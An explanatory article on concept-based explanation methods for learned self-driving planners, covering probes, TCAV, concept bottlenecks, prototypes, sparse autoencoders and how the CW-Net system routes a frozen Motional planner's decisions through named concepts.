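# Explaining a self-driving car's decisions with named concepts

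## What a driving planner computes and what there is to explain

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides which path the car follows over the next few seconds. Engineers used to write planners largely as hand-made rules, but many now train them as neural networks on recorded driving. Such a network is a black box, because people can inspect its numbers but can't tell from them why the car stopped suddenly. Concept-based explanation links the network's calculations to named features of the traffic situation, such as "close to cyclist", so that people can see what the planner responds to.

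*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes one such method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). Tomov and other engineers at the self-driving company Motional built it with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. To judge whether CW-Net's labels explain a decision, we first need to know what the decision consists of and where in the car it happens.

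### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a city street towards a delivery van standing in its lane. The car first detects the van with its sensors. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras capture the lettering and colour the car needs to read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust.

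A perception system reduces these signals to a list of objects. In DriveIRL, the Motional planner that CW-Net's planner derives from, each road user on the list has a type, a box with an orientation, and a speed. A detailed map adds lane lines, crosswalks and speed limits, and a route marks the lanes that lead to the destination. The planner uses all this to compute a trajectory, which is a series of positions, headings and speeds for the coming seconds. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The process repeats after the car has moved a little.

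Learned planners tend to fail in rare situations that nobody can forecast, so engineers surround them with checks that can overrule them. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes one such layer, built at Motional. It takes the planner's trajectory as a rough guide, sets limits around obstacles and road edges, and computes a new trajectory that respects those limits while staying close to the original. The team tested it on a private track with a learned planner called Urban Driver. When the layer was set to ignore other road users, the safety driver (a trained person who monitors the test vehicle from behind the wheel) had to take over twice because the planner did not stop for the vehicle ahead. With the full limits switched on, the same planner was used, but the car stopped safely behind that vehicle and the safety driver never had to prevent a collision. Heim and colleagues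 warn that the layer can mask unsafe behaviour, and they recommend comparing the planner's trajectory with the one the car finally drives.

Such checks can now use AI as well as rules. Waymo runs every trajectory its system proposes through a separate validation layer that it describes as AI-based.

Some cars have no separate planner. Instead, a single end-to-end network turns camera pixels into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president warns about competitors' growing reliance on such systems. He has a rival product to defend, and Waymo's system differs less from theirs than he suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass each other embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent something internally. The same components also produce readable objects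 and road elements, which Waymo uses for checking.

### Generating, filtering and scoring

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that works in three stages. A generator first produces candidate trajectories, which are possible paths and speeds for the car. They follow the route ahead with constant accelerations from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s² (moderate acceleration), and a typical scene yields 50 to 150 of them. Next, a safety filter computes what would happen if the car followed each candidate for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s². It discards any candidate for which the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever shrink below 1.5 metres. A neural network scores the rest, and the car drives the one with the highest score.

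Suppose the van is 30 metres ahead. A candidate that holds 10 metres per second covers 10 metres in the first second and needs at least 20 more to stop. That leaves no gap, so the filter discards the candidate and the network never scores it. At 40 metres the same candidate passes the filter, and if the car slows down anyway, it does so because of the learned scores. A passenger would see the car brake for the van in both cases, but at 30 metres a hand-written rule had already excluded driving on, and the network chose only how hard to brake.

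The generator also limits what the car can do. DriveIRL's candidates all lead back to the lane on the route, and its developers left lane changes out of the training data. If someone asks why the car did not move into the next lane, the scores don't explain it, because no candidate made that move.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, the preprint on CW-Net, started from a modified DriveIRL and gave its parts letters:

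- H, the scene encoder, turns the situation around the car into an embedding.
- G, the trajectory generator, proposes the candidates τ₁, τ₂ and so on.
- E, the joint encoder, combines the scene with one candidate and produces an embedding z for that candidate.
- R, the reward layer, turns z into a single number, the reward.

In symbols, zᵢ = E(H(scene), τᵢ), and the car follows the candidate with the highest R(zᵢ). Each z represents a scene together with one way of driving through it. This network, before anyone adds concepts to it, is the black-box planner.

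### How human driving teaches the reward

The reward function R is inferred from observed behaviour instead of written by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person specifies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from observed behaviour, and gives the example of a car that has to merge into a crowded freeway. Recordings of earlier merges can show what typical drivers prefer in safety and speed.

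For DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues used 182,032 recorded scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. In each scene they picked out the candidate τ* closest to the path that the human driver took. They then trained the network to make that candidate probable, under the formula

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all the candidates in the scene. Three candidates with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 thus have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the human took the one with 24 per cent, training raises its reward and lowers the other two, the 67 per cent candidate most of all. A further weighting, (1 − P)², concentrates the learning on scenes that the network still gets wrong. A scene in which the human's choice already has 90 per cent counts for a hundredth of its normal weight.

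In this formula, adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the other rewards in the same scene. A fact that raises or lowers every candidate's reward equally therefore can't explain the choice. An explanation of a stop has to name something that raised the rewards of the braking candidates relative to those that drove on.

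The recordings also show what the driver did but not why. Suppose drivers in Las Vegas slow down at crosswalks mostly when pedestrians are waiting there. A network could match them by responding to the pedestrians, to the crosswalk markings on the map, or to some mixture of the two. As long as pedestrians and crosswalks occur together, the training formula gives all three the same score, but the networks will behave differently when a pedestrian steps out where there is no crosswalk.

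### Why people cannot read the embedding

DriveIRL (2022) was still fairly easy to interpret. Its network received six kinds of hand-made feature for each candidate, including the time until a collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the largest jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). It then added up one weighted score per feature. Phan-Minh and colleagues could test a feature by removing it and retraining the network. When they removed the time until a collision, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055. This is good evidence that the feature matters across a thousand scenes, but it doesn't explain why the car made one particular stop. Each named score also partly reflected other features, because the features modified one another inside the network before the scores were added up.

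The numbers in a learned embedding don't even have names. Training only requires that R can compute good rewards from z, so no particular number has to represent pedestrians. The numbers aren't unique either. If R begins with weighted sums, as neural-network layers normally do, an engineer could combine the numbers in z into new ones with any reversible linear transformation and adjust R's weights to compensate. The rewards would stay the same, so the car would drive identically with an embedding that looks completely different. The embedding may well contain information about the pedestrian, but that information can be spread across many numbers, each of which also encodes something else.

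Concepts supply names. A concept is a named feature of the driving situation that a person can check, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". A concept activation is the value that the network assigns to a concept, usually shown as a probability. An activation of 0.9 expresses how strongly the network classes the situation under that name. It does not mean that the concept contributed nine tenths of the reason for braking, which depends on what the reward layer does with the value. (CW-Net forces the reward layer to work from such values.)

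How people interpret a display depends on their mental model, the idea of how the car decides that they use to predict its behaviour. Two passengers who watch the car stop behind the van may form different models. If one concludes that the car stops for any large object and the other that it stops for vehicles, both will expect it to stop for another van, but only the first will expect it to stop for a mattress in the road. An explanation is useful to the extent that it brings a person's mental model closer to how the car actually decides.

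### Plausible, faithful and true

Say the car brakes and a screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle". The message is plausible if someone in the car finds it convincing. It is causally faithful if it names something that the decision was actually computed from, here the planner's internal value for a stopped vehicle. It is true of the road if a stopped vehicle is there. Each of these can hold while the other two fail:

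- On a dark, wet night the passenger makes out a large shape ahead and accepts the message. The shape is a rubbish container, and the planner slowed because the speed limit dropped. The message is plausible, and that is all it is.
- On an empty road in full daylight, the planner's value for a stopped vehicle jumps by mistake and pulls down the reward of every candidate that drives on. The message is faithful. It is false of the road, and the passenger, who sees nothing ahead, does not believe it.
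- A van does stand in the lane, but hidden behind a bend, so the passenger doubts the message. The planner slowed for the lower speed limit. The message is true of the road, without being convincing or faithful.

A message is probably most misleading when it is plausible and true but unfaithful. Suppose the screen identifies a van that is in plain view, but the planner slowed because the speed limit changed. The passengers have no reason to doubt the message, so they conclude that the car brakes for vans. That belief fails on the first street that has a van and no change of limit.

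Writers on the subject sometimes conflate these properties. Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful and contrasts them with explanations in ordinary language, which he describes as "understandable but may not be accurate". "Accurate" here must mean accurate about the computation, since he reports that CW-Net's display in one test indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. An engineer can use such a message to locate the error, but a passenger who takes "accurate" to mean "true of the road" will look for the vehicle and lose confidence in the display.

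A label's faithfulness also covers only the part of the car it describes. A label that is faithful to the planner can misdescribe the braking if another system applied the brakes. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a case in which the planner chose a trajectory that would have hit a cyclist, but emergency braking stopped the car near the cyclist.

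### Who needs an explanation, and of what

A safety driver has only seconds to decide whether to take over. When DriveIRL drove on the Las Vegas Strip, the operator was trained to take over for unsafe behaviour and for situations outside the planner's scope, such as construction zones and bus stops. Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and Phan-Minh and colleagues count two takeovers for undesired behaviour. They count none in 8.5 miles with the filter. The driver can see through the windscreen whether a cyclist is there, but not whether the planner's decision depends on the cyclist, which bears directly on whether to wait or brake. Faithfulness to the planner therefore matters more to a safety driver than truth about the road. The explanation also has to be short enough to take in at a glance, and it should make clear when something other than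 the planner is controlling the car.

Engineers have time and recordings, and they need to know which part to repair. If a van is missing from the object list, they need to work on perception. If the list is right but the concept activation is wrong, the fault is probably in the planner's encoders or in how the concept was trained. If the activation is also right but the car still picks a bad trajectory, the fault may be in the reward layer, or in a generator that never offered a better trajectory. A single displayed concept isn't enough to locate the fault, so engineers also need to see the rejected candidates, their rewards and the trajectory that passed the later checks.

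Passengers can do little about the car's decisions. Tomov describes them wondering whether the car has detected a hazard they cannot see or has malfunctioned, and a label that is true of the road would resolve most of that uncertainty. Passengers are also the easiest people to satisfy with a label that only sounds right, because they have no recordings to check it against and no training in how the car fails. Eoin Kenny, the lead author of the CW-Net work, told MIT News that explanations in such high-stakes settings must not mislead. A misleading label may harm a passenger much later, on a trip when the car meets the same van and does not slow down.

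## Methods that tie a network's internal values to named concepts

Before a screen can show "approaching stopped vehicle", engineers have to connect that name to the numbers in the planner's embedding. Researchers developed most of the methods for this on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as bird species. The methods also apply to a planner if the embedding of a candidate trajectory replaces the picture's embedding and the reward replaces the class score.

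### Reading a concept out of an embedding

A linear probe is a small classifier that people train on the embeddings of a finished network. Suppose engineers want to know whether a planner's embeddings contain information about stopped vehicles. They label a few thousand recorded scenes by hand, run the planner on them and save the embeddings. Then they fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·z + b)

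comes out near 1 when the car is approaching a stopped vehicle and near 0 when it isn't. Here w·z is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The planner itself doesn't change. If the probe does well on scenes it was not fitted to, the embedding contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it does badly, the information may be missing, or the network may encode it in a more complicated way.

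A successful probe doesn't show that the planner uses the information. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, z₁, which is 1 when there is a stopped vehicle ahead and 0 otherwise, and z₂, which measures how far the candidate exceeds the speed limit. If the reward is R(z) = −2z₂, a probe that reads z₁ will always be right about whether there is a stopped vehicle ahead, but the reward layer ignores z₁. Setting z₁ to 0 in every scene wouldn't change how the car drives. This can easily happen in real networks, because an encoder that receives a list of all nearby vehicles may pass on facts about them that later layers don't use.

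Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, call interpretations from probes "suggestive but fraught" because, even when a weighted sum tracks a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the network's numbers so that only that concept changes. This makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the output.

### Measuring whether the output responds to a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went a step further with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user supplies a set of examples of a concept, such as photos of striped things, and a set of random photos. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their values at some layer of the network. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept. So far this is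 a probe. TCAV then asks how the output would change if the network's internal state moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's response to the input x, h computes the output from that layer, and ∇h lists how strongly the output depends on each number in the layer. In the example with two numbers, ∇R is (0, −2) and the vector for "stopped vehicle" is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 0 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 0. TCAV thus detects that the planner contains the information but doesn't use it.

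The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs in a class, such as all zebra pictures, for which S(x) is positive. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and 0.5 a neutral one. The score ignores the size of S(x), so a concept that raises the network's zebra score by a trivial amount for every picture gets a TCAV score of 1. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

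Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varied how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for some of the same networks. People correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

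Later work has raised doubts about TCAV's reliability. If stopped vehicles and speeding candidates often occur together in the examples, the classifier may produce the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The sensitivity is then −1.2, and the concept looks important although the reward still doesn't depend on z₁. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports this kind of entanglement between concepts, and also vectors that are inconsistent from one layer to the next or depend on where in a picture the concept appears. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that the direction that best separates two sets of examples can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the network's state, and that vectors from support vector machines, a widely used type of linear classifier, may produce arbitrary TCAV scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) examines the randomness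 that comes from the choice of random examples. Users can reduce this randomness by averaging the scores over several sets, but averaging doesn't correct a vector that consistently points in the wrong direction.

Even with a correct concept vector, a sensitivity score doesn't show how much the concept affects a planner's choice, which depends only on differences between the candidates' rewards. Suppose the reward falls by 2 for each unit of a concept. If the concept's value is 0.1 for the candidate that brakes and 0.9 for the one that drives on, the concept favours braking by 1.6. If the value is 0.9 for both, the concept favours neither candidate, but the sensitivity score is the same.

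### Computing the decision from concepts

Koh and colleagues changed the network so that the question of use is settled by its wiring. In a concept bottleneck model, the output is

y = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a short list of concept values and f computes the output from that list alone. An engineer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have as many units as there are concepts, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its own concept label. Because nothing reaches f except through g, the concept values are what the output was computed from.

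The team tried this on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, with the severity of arthritis as the output and ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs, as concepts. The other used 11,788 photos of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values. When the model is in use, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions, which it never met in training.
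- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's typical mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once and minimises the error of the output plus λ times the error of the concepts. A small λ lets the concept values drift away from their labels if that improves the output.

On the X-rays, the joint bottleneck did slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it did somewhat worse, naming the wrong species in 19.9 per cent of photos against the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent. Independent training raised the bottleneck's error to 24 per cent. The bottlenecks predicted the concepts more accurately than probes could recover them from an ordinary network, getting about 3 per cent of bird attributes wrong against about 9 per cent for the probes.

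A bottleneck also lets people correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with true ones, and correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An engineer could test a recorded stop the same way. If lowering "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.9 to 0 makes the planner choose to drive on, then its decision to stop in that scene depended on that value.

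How well such corrections work depends on how the model was trained. In a joint X-ray model with a very small λ, entering the true concept values made the grades slightly worse, because f had learned to use values that no longer matched their names. The effect also depends on whether f receives probabilities or the unbounded scores behind them. A person can correct a probability by entering 0 or 1, but a raw score has no obvious "true" value, so Koh and colleagues had to pick an extreme one from the training data. Corrections helped a bird model more when it passed on probabilities, but its error rate without them was higher (22.4 per cent).

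Concepts also depend on one another. If an engineer sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0, a concept such as "close to another vehicle" should probably change too, but a plain bottleneck doesn't change it. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) surveys several remedies. One uses an additional network to update all the concepts after a person corrects one of them. Another models the concepts with a joint probability distribution that includes their correlations. A third computes each concept from the ones before it, which is more accurate but slower, and speed matters in a planner that must make a new decision every fraction of a second.

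Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with the concepts as a side task. It predicted the concepts in one branch and the species in another, and misclassified only 16.2 per cent of the birds. Changing a predicted concept does not change the predicted species, because the two branches share only the layers beneath them. On a dashboard, this design and a bottleneck would look the same, since both would show a list of concepts with percentages, but the decision would depend on those concepts only in the bottleneck.

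Bottlenecks can also reduce errors when backgrounds change. In another of Koh and colleagues' tests, each bird species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different type afterwards. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a poor predictor of it. Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help in this way.

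The wiring makes the output depend on the concept values, but it can't guarantee that those values mean what their names suggest. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts in trained bottlenecks did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This could happen with the bird data because Koh and colleagues gave all the training photos of a species the same attribute labels. A network could then get the wing colour right by recognising the species from its beak. A concept value can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage.

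### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

An ordinary concept bottleneck needs concept labels throughout its training data, and it has to go through training as a bottleneck. A company that already has a good planner would rather keep it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert a trained network instead. They leave the network up to its embedding f(x) as it is and learn a concept vector cᵢ for each concept, as in TCAV, from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. They then measure how far the embedding extends in the direction of each vector,

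⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²,

and train a new final layer on these measurements. That layer is a weighted sum with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so a person can read which concepts count towards which class. A person can also edit it. If the layer relies on a concept that should be irrelevant, deleting one weight changes the behaviour for all inputs, whereas correcting a concept by hand changes a single case.

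The conversion needs few labels. On the bird photos, an ordinary bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach a similar result. The loss of accuracy varies widely. For a set of skin-lesion images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how reliably the network ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, with 1 as a perfect score. The original network scored 0.963, and a version that decided through only eight concepts scored 0.947. They also say that the converted network matched the original on a second set of lesions, but the score there fell from 0.821 to 0.736. On everyday pictures in 100 classes, accuracy dropped from 70 to 52 per cent because the 170 available concepts could not distinguish the finer classes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) likewise describes such conversions as often performing significantly worse than standard networks.

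Yuksekgonul and colleagues recover most of the loss with a residual, a second path that goes from the full embedding straight to the output. On the 100 classes it brings accuracy back to 68 per cent. For a planner, this would mean

reward = (score from concepts) + (score from the residual).

Suppose the concepts contribute 1.0 to the score for braking and 1.4 to the score for driving on, while the residual contributes 0.2 and −0.5. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the car brakes even though the concepts favoured driving on. A display that listed only the concepts would not show a passenger why the car braked. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the residual with the concept part held fixed, and found that it mostly changed predictions that the concepts alone got wrong. They accept that the residual may dominate when the concepts are inadequate. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept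 Cones* (2025) describes a version whose final layer receives both the concepts and the whole embedding, and notes that the extra path reduces faithfulness to the bottleneck. If engineers train all of that layer's weights together, the layer can come to rely almost entirely on the embedding.

### Comparing with examples

Some networks explain a decision by pointing to a similar case. A prototype network stores the embeddings of a number of typical examples, its prototypes. For a new input it computes the distance d to each prototype, turns the distances into similarities, and computes the output as a weighted sum of those similarities. A common formula for the similarity is

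log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores about 9.2, a distance of 1 scores 0.7 and a distance of 3 only 0.1. Close matches therefore dominate the result, and the explanation is the prototype that contributed most.

Prototypes that a network selects by itself can be hard for people to interpret. In a study with 15 users, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that only 27 per cent of the prototypes from ProtoPNet, a network of this type, were fully useful for identifying the class they stood for. The figure was 20 per cent for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

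The direct predecessor of CW-Net tries to avoid this problem by working with examples that people can understand. Kenny, Tucker and Shah, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) for agents that choose actions, such as a program that steers a simulated car. It wraps around an agent that has already finished its training and forces the agent to decide by means of the prototypes. The inputs are the trained agent and a set of example situations, and the outputs are an action and the examples that led to it. Kenny, Tucker and Shah report that the wrapped agents performed no worse than the originals. In a user study, PW-Net also led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than either standard explanation methods or no explanation. (People's trust is well calibrated when they rely on a system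 in the situations it can handle and are wary in the others.)

An example shows a whole situation but doesn't identify the part that mattered. If the closest prototype is a car waiting behind a van at a crosswalk, a passenger can't tell whether the van or the crosswalk mattered. CW-Net replaces single examples with named types of situation. In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues expect this to make the method more robust and to show which part of the training data influences the car at a given moment. They describe a tradeoff in which CW-Net can explain a stop by its resemblance to training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't explain why it finds the resemblance, and they suggest combining types with prototypes.

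### Finding concepts without labels

All of these methods start from a list of concepts that somebody thought of, and a planner may respond to something that isn't on the list. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided part of the labelling work with CLIP, a model that places images and written descriptions in the same embedding space. The embedding of the word "stripes" then serves as the concept vector for stripes. Because these vectors needed no labelled examples, the list could grow to 527 concepts, and accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 52 to 60 per cent. CLIP was less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. A planner that works from lists of objects has no text in its embedding space, so engineers can't use this method directly.

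A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list at all. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any one time. In its simplest form it computes

a = max(0, Wz + b) and ẑ = Va + c,

where a holds the features and ẑ is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second charges for every active feature. An embedding of 256 numbers might get 4,000 features, of which perhaps 20 are active in a given scene. Since each scene has to make do with a few features, a feature tends to capture a pattern that recurs as a unit, whereas a single number in z usually takes part in many patterns.

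The features come without names. To name one, a person or a language model looks at the scenes in which it is most active and proposes a name for what they have in common. If the top 20 scenes all contain a stopped van, the name might be "stopped van". That name is a guess from the strongest cases, and the feature may respond more weakly to bus stops or parked trailers. A reasonable test is whether someone given only the name can predict which new scenes will activate the feature.

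A name that passes still shows only that the pattern is present in the embedding, as with a probe. To find out whether the planner uses the pattern, an engineer can set the feature to zero, rebuild the embedding, and check whether the reward layer now gives another trajectory the highest score. However, the autoencoder never rebuilds the embedding perfectly, and the reward layer may depend on information that none of the features capture.

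*Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines this kind of discovery with a bottleneck. Its method extracts concepts from the embeddings of a trained image network, then uses a language model that can process images to summarise and score the concepts. It selects a set of these concepts, rebuilds each embedding from a few of them, and trains a final layer on the rebuilt embeddings. People no longer have to write the list of concepts or label examples, but they depend on the language model to name the patterns correctly.

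### What each method needs and what it can support

| Method | What people must supply | Effect on the decision | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Concept labels for a sample of inputs | None | The embedding contains information about the concept |
| TCAV | Examples of each concept and random counterexamples | None | A small shift in the concept's direction would raise or lower the output |
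| Concept bottleneck | Concept labels throughout the training data | The decision runs entirely through the concepts | The output was computed from these concept values |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Labels for a small sample, or written descriptions | A new final stage decides through the concepts | The converted network's output was computed from these values |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | The same | The concepts share the decision with an unnamed path | The concepts contributed a measurable part of the output |
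| PW-Net | Example situations | The decision runs through similarity to the examples | The action was computed from resemblance to these examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | No labels, but names and tests afterwards | None, unless someone edits a feature | The embedding contains a recurring pattern that fits the name |

For a safety driver, the most important difference in the table is whether a design routes the decision through concepts or leaves it unchanged. A probe could show "close to cyclist" at 95 per cent while the planner steers as if the road were empty. In a bottleneck, the reward layer at least receives that value, though it may give it little weight.

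Unlike a probe, a converted network needs an extra check, because its explanations apply to the converted version, which may decide differently from the original, as the drop from 70 to 52 per cent shows. If the converted planner drives the car, the explanations apply to the planner in use, but the engineers have to show that it still drives well. If the original drives and the converted planner runs beside it only to display explanations, they have to show that the two choose the same trajectories, though the two might still do so for different reasons.

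## How CW-Net makes the planner decide through concepts

CW-Net is also converted from an existing planner. Kenny and colleagues replaced the last layer of a planner that Motional had already trained with two new parts. The car then uses a short list of concept values to choose its path, and a screen shows those values to the person behind the wheel.

### What stays and what changes

The original planner scores each candidate trajectory with R(z), where z is the embedding of the scene together with that candidate. In CW-Net the score becomes

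reward = R′(C(z)).

C is a concept classifier, which takes the embedding and computes one value between 0 and 1 for each concept. R′ is a new reward layer that receives only those values. Every time the car plans, the computation runs as follows:

1. The scene encoder H, the generator G and the joint encoder E produce an embedding z for each candidate, as before.
2. C turns each z into a list of concept values. (At this point PW-Net would compare z with its example situations.)
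3. R′ computes a reward from each list, and the car follows the candidate with the highest one.

H, G and E are frozen, so training adjusts only the numbers inside C and R′.

The planner that Kenny and colleagues wrapped is more opaque than Phan-Minh and colleagues' DriveIRL, which scored a handful of hand-made features. Its scene encoder is HiVT, a network that other researchers designed to forecast how road users will move. HiVT encodes each road user together with its neighbours and the nearby lanes, then passes information between road users across the whole scene. In the 2024 preprint, the planner chooses from 146 candidates, of which the generator supplies 143 and a network predicts the other three. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version of Motional's system, competitive but with "notable gaps".

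Because of freezing, CW-Net and the original planner choose from the same candidates with the same embeddings, so any difference in how they drive in the same scene must come from C or R′. But freezing also limits what C can learn. If H doesn't encode other cars' indicator lights, C can't learn to detect that the car ahead is signalling. It could at best guess from something related, such as that car's position in its lane.

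With CW-Net, the original reward layer no longer affects where the car goes. The MIT News statement that CW-Net produces its explanations "without altering the original deep learning model" is therefore true only of the frozen parts.

The new route also carries very little information. R′ has to rank 146 candidates using only eight or ten numbers for each, and two candidates with identical concept values get identical rewards. If C output only yes or no for each concept, many candidates would tie, because slightly different ways of braking for a van would produce the same values. R′ therefore needs fractional values. The difference between 0.83 and 0.84 can determine which path the car takes, although a person reading the screen would hardly notice it.

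### An example with three candidates

The numbers and the formula in this example are invented. A car has three candidates: keep its speed, slow down, or stop. C computes two concepts. STOPPED expresses how far a candidate counts as bringing the car to a halt, so it differs between the candidates. ASV, short for "approaching stopped vehicle", describes the situation and is the same for all three. The reward layer computes

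score = STOPPED × (2 × ASV − 1).

| Candidate | STOPPED | Score if ASV is 0.7 | Score if ASV is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Slow down | 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.36 | −0.54 |

The decision changes at an ASV of 0.5. When ASV is 0.7, for example, the bracket is 0.4, so a candidate with a high STOPPED value gets a high score and the car stops. When ASV is 0.2, the bracket is −0.6, so the same STOPPED value lowers a candidate's score and the car keeps its speed.

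If the reward layer added the two values instead of multiplying them, ASV would raise all three scores equally. With ASV at 0.7 the sums are 0.75, 1.0 and 1.6, and with ASV at 0.2 they are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.1. Stopping scores highest both times, so ASV doesn't affect the decision. A concept can affect the choice only if its value differs between candidates or R′ combines it with something that does. The embeddings allow for both, because each z describes a scene and a candidate together, and C may well compute a different ASV for a candidate that brakes than for one that drives on.

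This formula can never make the car slow down without stopping. The score rises or falls in a straight line with STOPPED, so one of the two extremes always scores highest. Subtracting 0.5 × STOPPED² from each score, as a penalty for stopping completely, would fix that. The car would then slow down with ASV at 0.7, when the scores are about 0.02, 0.08 and −0.05, and stop only with ASV at 0.9, when they are about 0.04, 0.20 and 0.32. Neural networks can learn curves like this, but each curve makes it harder for a person to work out from the displayed values what the car will do.

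### The labels and the versions of the paper

Training C required driving data already labeled with the concepts that apply. The 2024 preprint describes two such datasets, one of 500,000 examples with 8 concept labels and one of 3 million examples with 10.

A concept such as "close to cyclist" describes the car's surroundings relative to the car, and it needs a boundary, because "close" could mean two metres or twenty. "Approaching stopped vehicle" applies only when there is a vehicle ahead, it is standing still, and the car is getting nearer to it. Once the car has stopped behind a parked van, the concept no longer applies, but someone who sees its value fall might think the planner has stopped detecting the van.

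Software almost certainly labelled these datasets by applying fixed rules to the recorded positions and speeds, because even 130 million labels, at one per second, would take a person more than four years without a break. C learns to predict these labels, so they determine what a concept means in CW-Net, and the concept's name only summarises that meaning. For example, a hypothetical rule for "approaching stopped vehicle" might require a vehicle within 30 metres that moves at less than 0.5 metres per second. A van creeping forward at 0.6 metres per second would then count as moving, although most passengers would call it stopped.

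MIT News reports that the training set contained 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The 2024 preprint instead gives totals of 70.5 million and 423 million, each exactly 141 times the size of the dataset. The multiplication most likely reflects the candidates: C works on one embedding per candidate, so a single recorded scene yields many training examples. It is unclear why the factor is 141 and not 146. At 141 examples per scene, 130 million would correspond to about 922,000 scenes, which matches neither dataset.

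The team may well have changed the data in the meantime. It posted the first preprint in November 2024 and revised versions in December 2025 and June 2026, and the article appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. MIT News published its account the same day but doesn't explain how it arrived at the number. The dataset sizes and the number of candidates from 2024 therefore describe the first version of the system, and the published version may differ.

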